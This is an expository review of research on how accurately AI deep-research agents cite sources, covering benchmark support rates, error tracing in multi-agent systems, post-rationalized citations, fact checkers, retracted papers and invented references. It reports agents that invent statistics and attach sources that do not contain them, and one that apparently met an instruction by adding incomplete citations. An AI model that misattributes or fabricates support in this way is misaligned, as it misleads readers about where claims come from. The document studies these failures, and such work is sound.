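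The definitions are useful, but some of the exact results look odd and need more caution. If 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of the accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. For GPT-5's agent, three of the eight measures came out at exactly 87.5% and a fourth at 12.5%, which would be a strange coincidence across 303 questions. GPT-5 was also the judge as well as the model behind the top agent, which may have helped that agent's score.

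### Why the figures differ so much

Results from earlier studies vary widely. In 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Two years later, DeepResearch Bench reported citation accuracy from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search, according to Rao and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues then found 39% to 77% for newer frontier models. These studies measured different things, so their results do not show a rise followed by a fall.

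Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so the tasks probably explain only part of the gap between those two results. The gap may also depend on how missing pages are counted. Rao and colleagues point out that DeepResearch Bench assumes cited pages can be opened. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 13 of them to invented addresses, and 80% of the remaining pages support their claims. The support rate is 80% if the invented addresses are left out, but about 70% if they count as unsupported.

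The unit of measurement can make an even bigger difference. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes Wu and colleagues' 2025 test of medical answers. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of whole responses lacked full support, but for GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements did. A response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If 70% of statements have support and errors are independent, a five-statement response has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being fully supported.

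Uncited claims also make the support rate depend on where the checker looks. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into small claims and found that the citation right after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. A page cited elsewhere in the answer, or a search result the answer never cited, supported many of the other claims. Only about 15% to 20% of all claims had no support in any of these places, so counting every source gives a support rate of 80% or more. The lower figure is more useful to readers, who usually can't see the uncited results and are unlikely to try every link.

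Studies also differ in how they treat partial support. *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark, tells its judge to use separate labels for full support, partial support, contradiction, insufficient material and no citation. It also tells the judge not to count a failed download as a contradiction. Separate labels let readers recalculate the score under a different rule, which they can't do with a single percentage.

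Some citation scores don't measure support. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, contains 100 tasks based on real requests to its deep research agent. Each task has an average of 39 grading criteria. About five of these, each weighted by importance, concern citation quality, and they mainly give credit for citing primary documents. An agent that accurately cited news articles could lose points for not citing the company filings behind them. The citation quality scores, which ranged from 42% to 65%, are therefore not the percentage of citations that supported their claims.

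Perplexity's own agent ranked first. The company had some influence over the result because it designed the benchmark, but parts of the design put its agent at a disadvantage. The tasks came from requests where users had seemed dissatisfied with the agent's answers, and experts revised any task on which the agent scored above 90%.

*DRACO* scores also depended heavily on the judge. The top agent's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper calls the ranking stable. The top two places did stay the same, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored below OpenAI's o3 agent with Gemini as the judge and nine points above it with Claude Sonnet. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard of later results, warns that Anthropic's models hold the top places under an Anthropic judge.

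The table shows how little the main figures have in common.

| Study | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 78–94% | Cited claims that the page supports |
| Onweller and colleagues | 39–77% | Claim–citation pairs, frontier models only |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 31–79% | Citations that support their statement, in the research agents and GPT-5 with search |
| Amani and colleagues | 30–46% | All claims, if the citation right after them supports them |
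| *DRACO* | 42–65% | Weighted points for citation quality, mainly for citing primary documents |

Comparing agents within a study is safer than comparing them between studies, because they faced the same tasks and rules. Even then, a judge may make more mistakes on one agent's reports than on another's.

### The models of autumn 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparable support rate for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 series. The figures above describe older models, and the latest ones may not do better, since some newer models in the test by Onweller and colleagues did worse than their predecessors.

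The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026). Zyskind asked three GPT-6 models and three recent Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not find and could not have seen in training, so the right answer was no.

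One question was whether a language model could predict from a handful of someone's past decisions which personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol answered that this had been "substantially" studied and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. The paper was real and relevant, but it tested different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

Zyskind found 43 cases in which the models described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important part, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. These figures cover only the strongest claims about earlier papers, on questions where such claims were likely to be wrong, so they don't give a support rate for all citations. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, without human labels to check it against.

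The models had put these overstatements in their answers, but they recognized most of them when Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately, usually with the full text. They rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In a larger test with modified research questions, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

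## Where support is lost between the source and the report

A support rate shows how often citations fail, but not which step caused the failures. In a multi-agent system, several models may rewrite a fact on its way from the page to the report. In AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, for example, a search service responds to each query with extracts from the top three pages and a short answer that summarizes them. Researcher agents turn this material into notes with citations, and the orchestrator writes the report mainly from the notes.

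One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to add tracking data on objects near the Moon to shared databases. It cited real articles about the Space Force's work in that region, but none of them mentioned the plan. The search service had made it up in its summary. A researcher agent copied the claim and the service's links into its notes, and the orchestrator condensed the notes into the sentence in the report. Both agents relayed the claim without distorting it but failed to catch the error.

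### Tracing an error to an agent

The case comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, in which Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare each agent's output with the text that agent received. Their judge model, GPT-5 mini, takes one sentence and looks for every passage in the agent's input that supports it. It then checks the citations on those passages and on the sentence itself. A sentence can fail in four ways:

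- **Hallucination:** The input does not fully support the sentence. One researcher agent described how to schedule automatic scaling in a Google cloud service, with the exact commands to type, and cited Google's documentation. The documentation has no such commands.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** The input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that have no citation. The orchestrator explained how some investment models show which market data they focused on, and linked to a journal article. It had taken the explanation from a researcher's note that cited nothing.
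- **Uncited output:** The input has citations, but the sentence has none. A researcher's note quoted Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders and linked to it. The orchestrator paraphrased the quotation and dropped the link.
- **Insufficient citations:** The sentence has citations, but they leave out a source it needs. A researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents.

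The judge checks for these errors in this order and stops at the first one it finds, so an invented claim without a citation counts only as a hallucination. Because the label depends on what the agent was given, a sentence written from memory counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

To trace errors in a finished report, the judge first finds the sentences that their cited pages do not support. It checks each one against the orchestrator's input. If the orchestrator made an error, the trace ends there. If not, the judge moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the check, until it finds an error or reaches an original page. In the Space Force case, the orchestrator and the researcher both pass and the search service fails.

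### Which agents make the errors

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three systems that led the open-source ranking of DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. On 20 of the benchmark's questions, citation recall (of the claims that need a citation, the share that their cited sources support) was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The team also sampled between 110 and 200 outputs from each role, whether or not they ended up in a report. The table shows how many contained an error.

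| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Search: written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner | 22.0% | not tested | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts the report | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that handle one page at a time did best. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize each page separately, while AI-Q summarizes all the pages returned for a query together, and most of its summaries contained an error. This suggests that claims lose support when systems combine sources. The choice of model seems to matter too, since TrajectoryKit's summaries failed far more often than MS-Agent's, even though the two systems' summary steps do much the same job.

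The systems also made different kinds of errors. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and most of the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs every agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other two systems use GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think the weaker model explains the difference. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by swapping the models.

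MS-Agent's low recall also has a more mundane cause. Its agents cite one another's notes by codes such as "02e74b", and some of these codes ended up in the final report. The judge ignored them because they mean nothing to a reader. Replacing the codes with the web addresses behind them should recover some of the lost support without changing the model.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, although its error rate was less than half the researcher's. The orchestrator writes the final report, so all its errors there reach the reader, while many of the researcher's faulty sentences never get into a report. About 41% of the claims that needed support in AI-Q's reports lacked it. If the orchestrator introduces errors into 31% of the sentences it writes, that alone would account for three quarters of these failures.

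The tracing rule also raises the share of errors attributed to the orchestrator. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator would expose some errors that the trace now misses. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the final errors were traced to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all of them were traced to the orchestrator.

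These percentages are approximate, because they come from only 20 questions and depend on an imperfect judge. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's label matched the human label 76% of the time. It agreed with people about which passages supported a sentence 75% of the time. Nobody checked its labels for the other two systems. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but a difference of a few points could easily come from the judge's errors.

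Commercial agents also lose support when they attach citations. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the logs of six agents, including OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's, from what their web interfaces displayed. When a cited page failed to support a claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They called the claim misattributed if another page supported it and fabricated if none did. Between 22% and 32% of all claims were misattributed or fabricated. The misattributed share of these claims ranged from a third for OpenAI's agent to two thirds for Salesforce's, so the agents had often retrieved a supporting page but cited a different one. The overall rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the team picked tasks that had made other agents hallucinate.

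### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to design two changes to AI-Q, and tested each separately. The first replaced the researcher's notes with word-for-word extracts from the pages the notes cited, because the extracts had the lowest error rate in the system. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. The table gives the results for all 50 English questions in the benchmark, with standard errors.

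| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Ban on uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

The benchmark's score for report quality hardly changed. The gains in recall, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, are about the size of their margin of error. If the results were independent, the first gain of 5.2 points would have a standard error of 5.7, and the 95% interval would run from about −6 to +16. All three versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a narrower range, but the published figures don't allow that. The two gains also don't confirm each other, because both would look too large if the original version happened to do badly in this test. The first repair's gain in precision is somewhat more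 certain, at 6.5 points with a standard error of about 3.6.

A second trace shows that banning uncited information cut sentences without a citation from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. But its citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations must have grown from about 22% of its errors to 47%. The orchestrator seems to have complied partly by adding citations that didn't cover the whole sentence. The researcher's share of the final errors also rose, from 15% to 23%, as one would expect if the orchestrator's errors had been hiding some of the researcher's.

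Better evidence supports showing the writer more of the original text. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* varied how much of each source a small model saw while it wrote. Increasing the amount from 400 characters to 1,500 raised the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58%. Both conditions used the same 63 tasks, and the 95% interval for the gain is 8 to 19 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. The result covers only one model and relies on automatic judges.

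Extracts can also mislead an agent that never opens the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after the models were trained. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, with a link to PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier. Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched with its own search tool.

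Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and several open models identical search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Differences in question difficulty could also explain this gap, but a smaller experiment suggests that reading the page helps. Google's open model gemma-4-31b was asked to check 50 outdated claims about sport. It accepted 14 when it had to find the right page among the results, and none when the prompt contained the page. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 when the prompt contained the page. Its internal activity in similar tests suggested that the new answer was often stronger at first, but that the remembered one became stronger near the end.

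### Whether the model used the page it cites

A model may write a claim from memory even when it has retrieved a page that supports it, so the page it cites may not be where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this from memory and then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, and it looks exactly like a faithful one. Citations that a separate program adds after the answer is finished are always unfaithful in this sense.

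A reader who only wants to check one fact can do so just as well with an unfaithful citation, one the model didn't rely on to make the claim, as long as the cited page supports it. Faithfulness matters more when the evidence is mixed, because a model that decides first and looks for sources afterwards may cherry-pick them. It also matters in fields such as law and medicine, where, as Wallat and colleagues point out, readers may find it hard to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim.

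To test for post-rationalization, the team took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite sources. They added the words to the end of another page and asked the question again. Words without context don't justify citing a page, so a model that now cites it is probably matching text. Command R+ cited the altered page in 12% of cases when the page was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

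The test needs a control, because a model might cite some of these pages anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added one and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Even without the added words, the model cited every page that the answer already cited for something else, so those pages cannot show whether the words have an effect. This casts doubt on the 55% figure. For relevant but uncited pages, the added words attracted a citation for 3% to 15% of claims, depending on the set of questions. The original 57% may therefore reflect Command R+ and its prompt more than models in general. Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original Qwen model.

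In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing a page that now contains the claim's words could count as following instructions. The test shows that a few matching words can change which source the model cites, but it can't show whether the answer came from memory.

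In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) address that question more directly by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asking again. A model that repeated the changed fact must have used the passages, while one that gave the original must have remembered it. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four larger models still attached a citation to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as they did to claims based on the passages.

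Models fell back on memory more often when the false date was further off, which is sensible because the passage looks more absurd. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave the false date but added the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. The experiment measures how models handle a conflict between the source and their memory, so it can't show how often they rely on memory when the two agree, as they usually do.

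Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard entailment model couldn't distinguish the remembered claims from the others, and they conclude that support checks by design cannot detect this problem. That must be right in ordinary use, because a remembered claim will pass any such check if the cited page agrees with it. But their experiment is weaker evidence for it, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates and a good checker should have caught the mismatch.

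To study how a model decides to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed the decision to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. In this small model, at least, the process that adds the citation seems partly separate from the one that produces the answer. Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on a full research agent.

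### Which of two good sources gets cited

Often several retrieved pages support the same fact, and the agent cites only some of them. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied what determines which of these pages the agent cites. They recorded a GPT-5.4 agent answering everyday questions and found 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and appeared to support the same fact. A human reviewer confirmed 103 of them. The researchers then replayed each conversation with the same search results, changing either the order of the two pages or the layout of one, and had the model write the answer again.

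A page rewritten with headings and lists received 0.5 more citations per answer than the same material in continuous prose (95% interval 0.2 to 0.84). The other page in the pair lost almost no citations, and total citations did not rise. The chance of a page being cited at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval includes zero, so the effect of layout on that chance is less clear. The two versions also differed slightly in wording, so layout may not explain the whole effect.

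The order of the search results affected which pages the agent cited much less than it first appeared to. In the original answers, the agent cited 85% of the pages that came first and 43% of those that came fifth, but search engines also put better pages first, so order alone doesn't explain the gap. When Selvam and Ghosh moved a page above the one it was paired with and changed nothing else, its chance of being cited rose by only 7.9 percentage points. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the chance didn't change.

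Chance also affects which pages an agent cites. When the team regenerated answers from identical input, the decision to cite a given page changed in 15% of cases. A single run is therefore weak evidence that an agent tends to cite one source over another.

The pages an agent retrieves but doesn't cite are harder to interpret. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, chatbots cited between 1.7% and 34% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform. Some of the uncited pages were surely irrelevant, but others may have influenced the answer.

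## Checking claims beyond the page they cite

A report can mislead even when every page it cites supports the claim it is cited for. Some claims have no citation to check, often because the writer combined several sources to make them. A cited page can also be outdated, disputed, retracted or unrepresentative of the evidence.

A 2011 study found that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, so a report that cites the study for this claim passes a check against its source. But *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points to newer studies with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies cover a wider range of conditions, such as high blood pressure, so they don't simply refute the older one. A reader deciding about treatment would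 still want to know about both findings.

### Claims without a citation

For the *DEER* benchmark, Han and colleagues sorted the 728 claims that experts had found in two reports by where their evidence came from:

- 272 claims (37%) had their own citation.
- 163 (22%) relied on a citation attached to an earlier sentence.
- 242 (33%) needed no citation, because they repeated other parts of the report, for example, or stated general knowledge.
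- 51 (7%) needed a source and had none.

*DEER* checks only the claims that have or inherit a citation. According to the abstract, it verifies uncited claims too, but the method only labels the unsourced ones, without checking whether they are true. The labels are also unreliable. GPT-5-mini recognized only about 13 of the 51 unsourced claims, and about two thirds of the claims it labeled unsourced belonged in other categories.

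In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether uncited statements are true. They had research agents write reports on the topics of 100 published survey papers. A language model then extracted the uncited statements from the reports and dropped those that were common knowledge. Two models with web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up the remaining statements. Each model judged every statement three times, and the majority of the six votes decided the result. The table gives results for three systems from July 2025, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

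| System | Cited statements per report | Cited page supports them | Uncited statements per report | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 88 | 79% | 39 | 96% |
| Google's deep research agent | 96 | 73% | 50 | 92% |
| OpenAI's o3 with search tools | 16 | 31% | 12 | 82% |

The higher percentage for uncited statements doesn't show that they are more reliable than cited ones, because the two percentages measure different things. A true statement fails the citation check if the cited page doesn't contain it, while an uncited statement passes if the judges can confirm it anywhere on the web. Agents may also leave citations off the statements they are least likely to get wrong. The six votes come from two closely related models, which may make the same mistakes.

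### Checking a claim against the wider literature

*DeepFact* applies one standard to cited and uncited claims alike: what the available literature establishes. Each sentence gets one of three verdicts, judged in the context of the full report:

- **Supported:** At least one source supports every factual part of the sentence, directly or by a valid inference, and no equally credible source contradicts any part.
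- **Contradictory:** A reliable source contradicts at least one part, and no equally strong source supports that part.
- **Inconclusive:** Nothing clearly refutes the sentence, but at least one part lacks adequate support, or the evidence conflicts without a clear resolution.

To reach these verdicts, Huang and colleagues built a search agent called DeepFact-Eval. It first reads the whole report to find out what the sentence refers to. Then it writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents through Google and has a smaller model summarize each one. Summaries leave out details, so the agent also writes follow-up questions for each document about anything that could decide the claim. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches once more before giving its verdict and reasons.

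Most earlier checkers split a sentence into small facts and compare each with search snippets. This works for simple facts, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, with no single sentence that confirms it.

### Specialists, hidden errors and the audit

Testing any checker requires claims with known answers, which usually come from experts. Huang and colleagues tested how well this works by recruiting doctoral students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student proposed research questions from their own specialty, chose three of the resulting AI reports and checked about 40 sampled claims from each report. The students knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

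Of the 143 hidden test claims, the team had confirmed 23 as supported and had planted an error in each of the other 120. One error, for example, changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Another changed a trait from one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores to the primary factor.

Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score, which treats the benchmark's labels as open to revision:

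1. A challenger, meaning an AI agent under test, checks every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons behind the current label, and changes the label only if the challenger has the stronger case.
4. The challenger gets its score, based on the revised labels.

The specialists acted as auditors for three increasingly strong challengers: an existing agent called SmolAgents, then DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The paper's four rounds include the one without help.

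Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts, and 120 of the 143 hidden claims were unsupported. A baseline of always answering "unsupported" would therefore score 83.9%, far above the unaided specialists and only ten claims below their final result. This rule would be useless in practice because it rejects every true claim. The specialists also had no reason to adopt it, since only about a quarter of the other claims they checked were unsupported.

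The number of planted errors the specialists missed is more informative. Working alone, they got 56 claims wrong. At most 23 of those were true claims they rejected, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors (28%) and possibly as many as 56 (47%). After the last audit they got 13 claims wrong, so they missed at most 13 planted errors (11%). That is a large improvement even if they had first missed only 33, though some of it may come from looking at the same claims again rather than from the agents' evidence.

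In the first audit, the specialist had been wrong and the agent right in 40 cases, and the specialist switched to the right answer in 32 of them. In 23 cases the specialist had been right and the agent wrong, and the agent misled the specialist in only four. In another 16 cases both had been wrong, and none of the 16 was corrected. An audit starts from a disagreement, so it can't find a mistake that the challenger and the benchmark share. A later challenger that makes different mistakes may find it.

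### How DeepFact-Eval compares with earlier checkers

For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" and scored each checker on 621 claims, including the hidden ones. The last column of the table is estimated from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
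| Always answering "supported" | about 60% | 100% | 100% |
| SAFE (snippets) | 56% | 41% | about 20% |
| FIRE (snippets) | 59% | 58% | about 40% |
| GPT-Researcher (research agent) | 69% | 99% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83% | 88% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 92% | about 20% |

Using GPT-4.1, as all the earlier checkers did, DeepFact-Eval led the best snippet checker by 25 percentage points and GPT-Researcher by 14 (95% interval 7 to 23). All four snippet checkers in the study did worse than accepting every claim would have. They tended to reject a claim when the search found no matching passage, while GPT-Researcher accepted most claims whose topic matched the documents it found.

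Part of DeepFact-Eval's lead may come from how the labels were made. The specialists revised them after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, but GPT-Researcher and the snippet checkers were not used to challenge any labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to the tendencies of the systems used to challenge it.

DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 expert labels from ExpertQA, an older benchmark. When specialists rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This offers some reassurance, but the specialists could use search engines and language models, so they may have shared some of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes.

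Thorough checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76%.

### Retracted papers

A journal may retract, or withdraw, a published paper, for example because of serious errors or fabricated data. The text may remain online, and a claim that repeats it will still pass the support test.

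Models can't reliably identify retracted articles from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. Without web access, the models identified only 12% to 18% of the articles as retracted. They often replied that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they had relied only on that text.

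Gaps in the training data may be part of the cause. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a search for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers. The collection included about a third of them, but no mention of the retraction for 79% of those.

Tools with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but many don't do so reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT-5 did best, with fully correct results for 8 of the articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which specialize in scientific literature, had no fully correct results.

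General research agents may be better at catching retractions than specialized academic tools, because they also find news and commentary about a paper. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay gave both kinds of tool a question based on the title of a retracted 2020 paper on mentorship. The deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity flagged the retraction, while scite, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo summarized the paper without mentioning it. The test covered one much-publicized retraction, so it is weak evidence about obscure ones.

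Adding retraction data to a search engine seems to greatly reduce how often it cites retracted papers. *MIT Technology Review*, in an article reproduced by beSpacific and the AI Incident Database, asked several tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. After Consensus began using retraction data from publishers, the Retraction Watch database and other sources, it cited 5 of the same papers.

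A tool can cite few retracted papers without checking for retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at finding the specific paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly by not finding them.

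*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific research:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}$$

Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. The paper estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998, or one bad citation in 500, even if it never checks for retractions. Retractions are rare, so the score is informative only on topics where retracted papers are common.

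### Secondary and unrepresentative sources

If a press release exaggerates a study and an agent repeats the press release accurately, the citation passes a check against the press release but would fail one against the study. No one appears to have measured how often research agents cite reviews, press releases or news stories when they could have opened the original study. *DRACO* gives credit for citing primary documents, but its citation scores don't show whether an agent had access to the originals it failed to cite.

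Even when an agent links to the original study, it may not have read the whole paper. A reviewer at McGill University found that Consensus's quick mode summarizes papers from their abstracts alone. Its slower modes use the full text only if the paper is open access or the user's university library provides it. An abstract can leave out limitations and exceptions that the full paper describes.

A set of accurate citations can also be a poor sample of the evidence. *ReportBench* compares each agent's references with those in a human-written survey on the same topic. About 39% of the references from OpenAI's agent also appeared in the survey, compared with 15% for Google's. Each agent found less than 4% of the surveys' references. The surveys averaged 153 references each, more than a short report needs, and experts would disagree about which ones to include, so low overlap doesn't prove bias.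 But checking each citation separately can't show whether the agent left out studies that disagree with its claims.

### References to papers that don't exist

An agent may cite a real paper that says what the agent claims, but that paper may rely on a reference that another author's language model invented. The agent's citation would then pass a check against the paper, even though the source behind the paper's claim does not exist.

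Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how common such references are. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, which hosts published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in scholarly databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

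Some real references also fail to match, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The team therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess over that baseline as invented. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN.

Zhao and colleagues estimate from these rates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 non-existent references. The estimate assumes that the trends up to August continued for the rest of the year. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team had sampled only a tenth of recent papers. Anything other than invented references that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The method also misses invented references that reuse a real title, which lowers the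 estimate.

Another audit of PubMed Central found far fewer fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an automated check of 97.1 million references that flagged 4,046 as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for August 2025 alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the automated check covered only references with a standard identifier, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains, so it missed fabricated references without one. It also judged references individually instead of estimating an excess. Both audits found a steep rise. In the automated check, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

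A flawed counting method can greatly overstate how many references are fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in surveys of language model research were fabricated. A second check, which read the references from the papers' source files, found a rate of about 0.14%.

Most of the invented references get through review before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of those references were still in the published versions. Retracted papers also continue to be cited. In a random sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that 53% had been cited a year or more after the retraction, though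 some of those citations may discuss the retraction.

Invented references can start to look real because Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries with no corresponding publication. An agent that searches for such a title will find a record and may take it as proof that the paper exists. The audit has the same weakness, because it counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

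## Whether agents follow the evidence to the records when a summary offers an answer

Research agents can often get an answer either from detailed records, such as a company's ledgers, logs and certificates, or from a news story or management summary based on them. The summary is quicker to use, but it may be wrong, and an agent may have to check the records to find out. Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this with *DRNoise*, a set of 100 questions released in July. Given only the records, four of the five models answered between 82% and 96% of the questions correctly. When the team added one document with a wrong answer, the same four models got between 1% and 26% right.

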